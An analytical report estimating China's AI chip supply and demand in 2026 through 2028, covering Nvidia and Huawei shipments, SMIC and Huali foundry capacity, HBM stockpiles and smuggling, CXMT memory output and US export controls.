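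Shipments understate orders when a product sells out. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that Huawei's 910C was sold out and that Chinese chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200. Orders aren't a reliable measure of demand either, because buyers in a shortage often order the same chips from several suppliers and cancel later.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, gave the closest thing to an estimate of the chips buyers would take if they could. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), he complained that American policy was handing Huawei a Chinese market worth $50 billion. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000, so $50 billion would buy 1.25 million of them. On paper, each B300 is 6.75 times as fast as an Ascend 950, so Huawei would have to make more than 8 million 950s to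 replace them. Huang had an obvious interest in giving a large figure, but even a quarter of that demand would exceed Huawei's annual output of AI chips.

The need for computing power is even harder to measure, because Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The chips shipped inside China give a minimum. If the Nvidia chips in IDC's count were as powerful as an H100 on average, and all the others matched Huawei's average of about 0.59 H100-equivalents, the half-year total would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 2.9 million a year.

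That estimate could be badly wrong, because 凤凰网 says IDC didn't specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included the powerful B200 and B300. AdValorem says those two weren't included, but doesn't explain how it knows. The half-year total would be about 0.9 million if the Nvidia chips were all H20s, a slower model that Nvidia designed for China, and 3.4 million if they were Nvidia's newest models.

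Nvidia's count is also puzzlingly high. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in mid-July that deliveries of the H200, the main chip Nvidia had permission to sell, were negligible. Most of the 678,000 must therefore have been other chips, perhaps weaker ones that don't need a licence, older stock or smuggled chips.

### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It puts Nvidia's output in those years at 4.5 million and 5.9 million. The 2026 estimate for Huawei includes 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the older 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT, a version of the 950 with faster memory.

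The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which matches Epoch AI's total. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because both figures depend on what Huawei intended to make. Half of Epoch AI's total, the 750,000 for the 950PR, comes from a report on Huawei's plans.

IDC's count is a better check. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026, which is 38% of 1.5 million. In the first half of 2025 it shipped a little over 300,000, also about 38% of Epoch AI's total for that year. Huawei would therefore reach 1.5 million if its shipments rise from the first half to the second by the same proportion as in 2025, which means shipping about 930,000 chips between July and December.

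Huawei has grown quickly, but not by enough to make up for Nvidia's decline. Nvidia's shipments in China fell by 44%, or about 530,000 chips, from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose by about half as many chips.

Some claims put Huawei's market share higher than IDC's count does. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's head, said Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though Huawei conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. IDC's count put Nvidia ahead by 106,000 chips in the first half. Both could be right if Huawei overtook Nvidia over the summer, or if Xu left out chips that reached China unofficially. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, gives a projection that Huawei will have roughly 60% of the market by the end of 2026. That is more than twice Huawei's share in IDC's count and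 looks too high.

### Why a chip count overstates supply

Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million into 23 million. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power, or at most 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. The average Ascend made in 2026 equals 0.59 of an H100, while the average new Nvidia chip equals 3.9 H100s.

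The conversion still overstates the Ascend's performance relative to Nvidia's chips, because it uses rated speed, which a chip reaches only when it always has data to work on. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so an Ascend probably spends more of its time idle. Training a leading model also takes tens of thousands of chips, and the time they spend exchanging data grows with their number. Replacing each Nvidia chip with six or seven Ascends increases that time.

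Half of Huawei's chips are also specialised. Huawei designed the 950PR, which has slower memory, for processing prompts. It is less suited to generating answers, which depends more on fast memory.

Huawei also cannot count on repeating all of this output. Epoch AI expects the 430,000 910Cs to use up Huawei's remaining stockpile of foreign parts. Each 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 H100s, and together they account for almost 40% of the computing power Huawei will produce in 2026. Huawei will need more dies from Chinese foundries to replace them in 2027.

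Huawei's plans for new chips will probably increase that need. In September 2026, Huawei said the Ascend 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned (Ma, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, 2026). The Ascend 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029 (ABC News, *Huawei unveils new chip technologies*, 2026).

Huawei expects the 960 to be twice as fast as the 950, and the 970 to be twice as fast as the 960. Epoch AI says SMIC will make both the 950 and the 960 on its N+3 process. If so, most of the 960's improvement must come from larger dies or more dies in each package. If the 960 needs twice as much silicon as the 950 to do twice the work, each wafer will supply half as many chips but the same total computing power. The faster chip would be useful to customers, but it wouldn't ease the shortage of wafers. By moving the 960DT forward,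 Huawei may also have moved some of its demand for wafers to a time before Huali can help meet it.

### The other designers

The table converts IDC's shares into approximate chip numbers, using a total of 2.008 million.

| Supplier | Share, first half of 2026 | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | 100,000 |
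| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | 60,000 |
| All others | 19% | 380,000 |

Nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more chips than a year earlier. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) reported in June that Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate the market for AI servers. IDC's count supports this for Huawei, but Cambricon shipped fewer chips than T-Head and about a sixth as many as Huawei.

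At their first-half rate, T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon would together ship about 760,000 chips a year. Making all the dies at SMIC, at the defect density assumed earlier, would take about 2,500 wafers a month if each chip had as much silicon as an Ascend 950, or about 9,000 if each were the size of a 910C. The higher figure is almost half of the lowest estimates of SMIC's total advanced capacity, so some of these chips probably have smaller dies or use dies from foreign foundries.

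Biren, the only designer that Reuters linked to Huali's line in March, is much smaller. Hart gives its revenue for the first half of 2026 as $183.9 million, though Biren's own accounts would be a better source. That is nearly 2,000% more than a year earlier, mostly because revenue was then only about $9 million. At an assumed price of $10,000 to $20,000 per chip, Biren would have sold 9,000 to 18,000 chips in six months. If each contained as much silicon as a 910C, making them would take only 200 to 430 wafers a month at SMIC's assumed defect density.

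According to Ma's article on the chip industry, MetaX, another designer of AI processors, says its C600 chip is made with an entirely domestic process and entered mass production in May. If the C600 is a 7 nm class chip, SMIC almost certainly makes it. MetaX was still designing the C600's successor, the C700, for an advanced domestic process.

Unlike companies that only design chips, Alibaba and Baidu also run large data centres. If Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, can't get enough wafers, Alibaba has to buy chips from Huawei or another rival, or do without.

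*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) describes the lack of 7 nm class capacity as a more immediate problem for China than chip design. IDC tracks only eleven Chinese suppliers, so at least four of the fifteen chipmakers aren't on its list and probably sell very few chips. SMIC also gives them low priority, so they may get a prototype made there and then wait a long time for volume production.

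### SMIC's results as evidence of a shortage

SMIC's 2026 accounts show that it has more orders than it can easily fill. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter and told customers to expect "fairer pricing", meaning higher prices. Quarterly revenue passed $3 billion for the first time, up 36.1% from a year earlier, and net profit nearly tripled to $479.2 million.

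Third-quarter revenue rose again, to $3.19 billion, above the upper end of SMIC's forecast. According to Ma's report on those results, co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said customers in China had increased their orders faster than others and SMIC had shifted capacity towards them. China accounted for 90.8% of sales.

These figures cover every process SMIC runs, so they are weak evidence about 7 nm. SMIC's total capacity is roughly a million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, so an advanced capacity of 20,000 to 45,000 300 mm wafers a month would be about 4% to 10% of the total. Even at 10%, a fall in the advanced lines' utilization from 100% to 70% would lower SMIC's overall utilization by only three percentage points. Higher prices also raise revenue without increasing chip output.

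Zhao attributed the unexpected growth to specialty memory, controller chips and BCD chips, which handle power supply and similar tasks. These aren't AI processors either. AI servers use many of them, so the AI boom helps explain the growth, but foundries generally make them on much older processes.

Zhao's outlook is more relevant to Huali. He said that demand for computing power still exceeded supply and that the industry generally expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. He thought computing chips might remain scarce after that. As a foundry executive, Zhao has reason to encourage customers to order early. If the shortage does last that long, it would cover Huali's first year or more of volume production.

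In August, five months after the first report on Huali, James also called SMIC China's only 7 nm class foundry. This is weak evidence that Huali wasn't yet selling 7 nm wafers in volume.

### How policy moves demand

Many Chinese companies would buy Nvidia chips if the US and Chinese governments allowed it. Epoch AI assumes that the Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000. At that price, it has less than a third of the B300's rated speed per dollar but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some work. Demand for Chinese chips therefore depends heavily on what the US lets Nvidia sell and what China lets companies import.

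The United States agreed in 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The chip has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips had to pass through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff.

Beijing then limited the purchases, and in August 2026 it was approving imports case by case, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent. American licences were understood to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that these chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. Buyers could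 therefore use far fewer chips than the licences allowed.

*Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia was still forecasting no data centre revenue from China at the end of August. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) gives $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia reported for its whole data centre business, but it was a substantial amount in China. At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each, it would have bought 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, with about 40% as much computing power as the chips Huawei makes in an average quarter of 2026.

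On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule aims to restrict remote access to advanced chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The next day, Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as interim chief executive, said that Nvidia would stop selling the H200 in China.

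Chinese buyers reacted within weeks. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report published on 2 December, cited four people as saying that the three companies were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. Reuters called the services threatened by the new restrictions a key source of the companies' processing power.

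The lost H200 sales alone would be hard to replace. A year of sales at the autumn rate would have provided 320,000 to 380,000 H100-equivalents. Matching that would take roughly 640,000 to 770,000 Ascend 950s, about half as many chips as Huawei's output for 2026. At SMIC's assumed defect density, those chips would need 2,100 to 2,500 wafers a month, most of the capacity of a line that processes 3,000 a month. Companies that can no longer rent chips abroad will add to the demand. They can shift their budgets in a few weeks, but a wafer takes five to eight months to become a finished chip, so in early 2027 the extra money will mostly lengthen waiting lists and raise prices.

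Beijing's targets also favor domestic chips. *AI半導体量産に走る「ファーウェイ」* (2026), an article in the Japanese magazine FACTA, refers to a national strategy of 70% domestic production by 2028, probably for semiconductors in general. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports analysts' forecast for AI chips alone.

A market-share target can be a poor guide to supply, though. By IDC's count, the five largest Chinese suppliers had 47% of the market. Without Nvidia's chips, the same five would have had 71%, but China would have had a third fewer AI chips. Nvidia's withdrawal could bring Chinese suppliers' share close to the forecast 90% even if Huali and SMIC made no more wafers.

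### Huali's possible output and who would gain

The table compares these figures with a full year's output from Huali at 3,000 wafers a month, assuming the whole line makes chips like the Ascend 950. That output would be 910,000 chips at the defect density assumed for SMIC, or 320,000 at twice that density, before packaging losses.

| Compared with | Chips a year | Huali at SMIC's assumed defect density | Huali at twice that density |
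|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 1.5 million | 61% | 21% |
| T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon, at their first-half rate | 760,000 | 120% | 42% |
| All AI chips shipped in China, at the first-half rate | 4.0 million | 23% | 8% |
| Ascend 950s needed to replace H200 sales at the autumn rate | 640,000–770,000 | 118–142% | 42–50% |
| Ascend 950s needed to fill Huang's $50 billion market | 8.4 million | 11% | 4% |

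The right-hand column is the safer estimate for a new production line. At that defect density, Huali could supply a meaningful number of chips to the smaller designers but replace only about half of the lost H200s. Its 2027 output would be lower still, because volume production will likely start around the middle of the year.

Biren would gain the most relative to its size, since it has few other ways to get wafers. A sixth of Huali's line, or 500 wafers a month, could be enough for Biren to exceed its sales in the first half of 2026. MetaX could benefit too, since it hasn't finished the C700 and could still design it for whichever foundry offers more wafers. SMIC has no domestic competitor at 7 nm and has been raising prices, so a second foundry would give Kunlunxin and Hygon better terms as well as more chips.

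Huawei needs the most wafers, but SMIC already gives it priority. If Huawei took most of the output of Huali's line, the SMIC wafers it gave up would probably go to Cambricon and T-Head, which are next in priority, before Biren.

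## Memory supply as a limit on AI chip output, 2026 to 2028

The estimates so far assume enough memory for every good logic die, but there wasn't enough in 2026. Extra wafers from Huali will add AI chips only if designers can find memory for them. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which US rules largely bar from selling it to China.

### What the memory does

An HBM stack is a pile of memory dies, usually eight or twelve, connected to the logic die by thousands of tiny wires. The logic die does the arithmetic but can store very little, so it has to keep fetching the model's weights, the numbers set during training, from the HBM.

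Suppose a model's weights take up 100 GB and the chip has to read all of them for each step of an answer. The Ascend 950DT's memory delivers 4 TB a second, enough for 40 steps a second. The 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 TB a second, enough for 16. Both chips use the same logic dies, according to Epoch AI, so the difference comes from the memory. A logic die without memory can't run a model, so no one can sell it as an AI chip.

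The two chips share their logic dies, so when HBM runs short, Huawei can still use 950 dies by packaging them as 950PRs. Huawei is not known to do anything similar with dies for the older 910C.

### Huawei's memory in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output from the number of chips each source of memory could support. The last column converts these chip counts into H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | Computing power (H100-equivalents) |
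|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

Chinese HBM therefore supports about a seventh of the computing power. The 950PR's memory is probably similar to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones. In an image said to show the chip, the memory modules are too far from the logic dies to be HBM, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was already producing LPDDR in volume at the start of the year.

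The 950PR also explains why an earlier forecast was too low. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that without more foreign HBM, Huawei couldn't make even 1 million Ascends in 2026. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half of the year, so Huawei will probably pass a million. But half of the chips in Epoch AI's total don't use HBM, and the other 750,000 fit the forecast fairly well.

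### The stockpile

The United States announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024, long after officials and the press had first signalled them, and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western chip designers, shipped 7 million stacks to China that month. Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks in all, and other sources brought the total to about 13 million.

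Epoch AI estimates what was left for 2026 as follows:

- The 13 million stacks held 16 GB each. If 80% went to Huawei, it had about 166 million GB.
- In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. If one package in five failed, they used up 122 million GB.
- The remaining 45 million GB would fill 350,000 910C packages, of which 280,000 would work.
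- HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's 910Cs and saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, which brings the total to 430,000.

Each ten-percentage-point change in Huawei's share of the stockpile changes the result by 130,000 chips. The conclusion that the stockpile runs out in 2026 is more reliable, because Huawei was using it at a rate of several hundred thousand chips a year and couldn't legally refill it. The 910C was also sold out by August, which is consistent with a shortage, though a chip can sell out for other reasons.

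### Smuggled memory

The US rule bans exports of HBM by itself, but whether a packaged chip can be exported depends on its processor. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information on how smugglers exploit this. One smuggler runs a design firm that makes processors too weak for data centres. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them, and the packages are shipped to Hong Kong as weak processors. Couriers carry them into mainland China, where workshops throw away the processors after melting the solder and removing the memory, a process that cracks or warps many of the stacks.

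The report doesn't say how much memory arrives this way. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020.

Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. Two Samsung distributors had unusually high revenue, and the estimate assumes that the excess came from selling restricted HBM at $15 per GB. That price may be much too low for late 2026. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that the price of one unit of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If a unit is a stack of 24 to 36 GB, that is $110 to $170 per GB. The distributors would have received less than the street price in China, but even at $45 per GB, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory, enough for about 27,000 950DTs instead of 80,000.

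Huawei nevertheless seems to be counting on foreign memory for its next chip. According to Stan, Huawei has told some customers that the Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, will mostly use HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. The 960DT has 288 GB of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), which is eight to twelve stacks. At $4,000 each, the stacks would cost $32,000 to $48,000 per chip, about as much as Huawei was quoting for a whole 950DT in September. Few customers are likely to pay that for large numbers of chips.

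### How fast Chinese HBM could grow

CXMT mostly makes DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. HBM consists of stacked DRAM dies, so CXMT can make more HBM by using more of its DRAM wafers for it. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, SemiAnalysis, June 2026) gives the most detailed forecast.

| End of year | CXMT's total wafers a month | For HBM | HBM share |
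|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

These are year-end rates, so Epoch AI adjusts for lower output earlier in the year, as well as for a five-month lag from wafer to finished chip. Together, the adjustments cut its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by three-quarters. If CXMT expands evenly between the dates in the table, roughly 110,000 of its HBM wafers will end up in finished chips in 2026, 400,000 in 2027 and 740,000 in 2028.

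Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of the memory dies work and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, so about a quarter of the dies on each wafer end up in usable HBM. A 70% yield on an eight-die stack means that each die is added successfully about 96% of the time. At that rate, 59% of twelve-die stacks would survive assembly.

CXMT also has little commercial reason to make HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and it earns a higher margin because ordinary memory is scarce worldwide. CXMT wants to raise 29.5 billion yuan from its stock market listing, and its plans for the money don't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues assume that government pressure will push it to expand HBM production anyway, so their forecast depends partly on Chinese policy.

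Reports since then suggest that CXMT is making progress but is still far from volume production. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) said in January that technical barriers were delaying CXMT's HBM3, the generation before HBM3E. By June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT might skip HBM3. In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* said mass production could follow in 2027.

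Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (28 October 2026) cited two people who said that CXMT's HBM3E yield was 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One expected limited production to begin within two months. One also said that the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. The yield is close to the 25% that SemiAnalysis forecast in June for HBM3, which is easier to make, so CXMT may be doing slightly better than expected. The volume looks worse, though, because *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 25 November 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

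This casts doubt on Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM. Each chip has four stacks, so that many chips would need about 1.2 million stacks, allowing for packaging failures. It seems unlikely that China could have produced that many without anyone calling it volume production. Downing notes that Huawei ships HBM under its own name without saying who makes it, so an undisclosed supplier is possible, but it is more likely that many of those chips will arrive in 2027.

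Digital Today, a South Korean outlet, reports that CXMT will switch 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3, with mass production by the end of 2026. That figure is twice the SemiAnalysis forecast and appears to be a plan. The SemiAnalysis forecast is better supported because SemiAnalysis checked its figures against CXMT's filings, which show that about 99% of 2025 revenue came from ordinary memory.

Other Chinese companies won't add much to China's HBM supply soon. Epoch AI assumes that XMC, a smaller memory maker in Wuhan, produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, CXMT and XMC, which it groups with YMTC, should be able to reach volume production in 2026 or 2027, but the assembly steps may hold them back. Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* says YMTC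 will concentrate on that assembly work. JHICC makes small amounts of an older type of HBM, according to TrendForce.

### Whether memory or wafers are scarcer

Liang and Li compare SMIC's 7 nm capacity with chip design, not with memory, so their warning about that capacity doesn't directly contradict Epoch AI's view. Liu Gang, a Chinese economist quoted by Ma, also says that innovative designs aren't enough if manufacturing can't keep up, but manufacturing includes memory production.

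Epoch AI assumes in its model that HBM limits Huawei's output through 2028, so the model doesn't settle the question either. In a footnote, Epoch AI notes that its figures become upper limits if logic wafers or packaging run short first.

As a rough test, the table uses the wafer estimates from earlier sections to show how many wafers China's main users would have needed from SMIC in 2026. All the figures use the defect density assumed for SMIC's process, and the Ascend figures also assume that one package in five fails.

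| Product | 7 nm class wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 1.07 million Ascend 950s | 4,400 |
| Dies for 430,000 910Cs | 0 if all came from TSMC; 6,300 if all came from SMIC |
| Chips from T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon | 2,500–9,000 |
| Huawei's phone processors | 8,000–11,000 |
| Total | 15,000–31,000 |

If SMIC could start only about 20,000 advanced wafers a month, its lines were probably full, and wafers and memory were both scarce. If it could start 45,000 to 60,000, it had plenty of spare capacity and memory was the main limit. The dispute over whether memory was the main limit is therefore largely a dispute over SMIC's capacity. Lower yields would also make wafers scarcer. At twice the assumed defect density, the 950s alone would take about 12,500 wafers a month.

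For chips that use HBM, though, memory is probably the tighter limit. Reuters's two sources said that Chinese designers couldn't get enough advanced memory to raise output. Patel and colleagues note that in trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but didn't ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC. Patel and colleagues favour strict HBM controls, but the request is still good evidence of what China's government thought it lacked.

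The price evidence is more mixed. In September, Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) attributed sharp price increases at Huawei and Cambricon to the cost of HBM. Huawei's quote for the 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). That is almost twice the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed. But 华尔街见闻's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000 over the year, and the 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. The 950PR has no HBM, yet its price rose by about a third, more than the 910C's, so costlier ordinary memory or strong demand must explain part of the increase.

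The same prices suggest that the two Ascend 950 chips face different limits. After packaging losses, a wafer supplies about 20 working 950s, which would sell for about $750,000 as 950DTs or $240,000 as 950PRs. The same wafer could instead supply processors for about 315 phones, which would sell for $220,000 at an assumed $700 each. These figures are revenue, not profit, but the gap for the 950DT is so large that Huawei would probably have moved wafers from phones to 950DTs if it had the memory. The 950PR would bring in only slightly more than the phones, so a shortage of wafers could limit its output.

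Smaller designers can be short of both foundry capacity and HBM. Huawei gets priority at SMIC, and Epoch AI assumes that it also takes 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba compete for more. By Epoch AI's figures, the quarter left for everyone else in 2026 would be enough for only about 70,000 working chips with 96 GB each. T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon were shipping ten times that many a year, so most of their chips must use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, or other kinds of memory. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened, but does not make clear which component was short.

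A designer like Biren could get wafers from Huali and still have no chips to sell because it lacked memory. Huali's line would help only if the designer already had memory in stock, could afford smuggled HBM, or had designed its chip for ordinary memory.

### When logic wafers would become the limit

Chips with ordinary memory are the quickest way around the HBM shortage. Huali's 3,000 wafers a month could supply about 730,000 chips like the 950PR a year after packaging losses, or 260,000 if the defect density is twice that assumed for SMIC. Making 730,000 would nearly double Huawei's planned 2026 output of that chip and require about 116 million GB of memory. If a CXMT wafer yields about 1,500 GB of ordinary DRAM, that would take 6,500 wafers a month, less than 2% of CXMT's capacity. CXMT already knows how to make this memory, though it would be expensive.

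Huali's line would be most valuable in this case, possibly as early as 2027. The main uncertainty is how much demand there is for chips best suited to processing prompts. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's published plans through 2029 that the company intends to rely on low-bandwidth memory again, but notes that a severe shortage could change those plans.

Designers could also pair more logic with each gigabyte of HBM, as the 96 GB version of the 950DT already does. The same amount of HBM is enough for 50% more of these chips than of the 144 GB version, and making them takes 50% more logic wafers. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is considering something similar for a future chip.

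Huawei's newer designs mostly have more memory relative to their computing power. The 910C has about 160 GB for each H100-equivalent of computing power, the smaller 950DT has about 190 GB, and the 960DT will have close to 290 GB if it is twice as fast as the 950. With the wafers that CXMT should have ready for 2027 and no improvement in yield, Huawei could make about 820,000 of the smaller 950DTs or only 270,000 960DTs. The 950DTs would need about 3,400 logic wafers a month and the 960DTs about 2,200. SMIC could probably supply either amount, so Huali could add little unless Huawei accepts less memory per chip.

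The third possibility is a rapid rise in HBM supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under 1 million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM in 2028, up from about 120,000 in 2026. That would take about 8,000 logic wafers a month at SMIC's assumed defect density, or 23,000 at twice that density. If SMIC's capacity is still near the low estimates, phone chips and other designers' chips would leave too little of it for Huawei's AI chips, and Huali's wafers would directly increase AI chip output. If SMIC reaches the 80,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2027, Huali's wafers would matter much less.

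CXMT could bring that date forward by reaching the 60,000 wafers that Digital Today reports, or by raising its yield. At SK Hynix's yield of 70%, the same wafers would give almost three times as much HBM. Washington could speed things up more by easing the HBM controls, as Beijing has asked, although SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have little memory to spare. Wang and colleagues expect memory to remain scarce worldwide, possibly until 2028.
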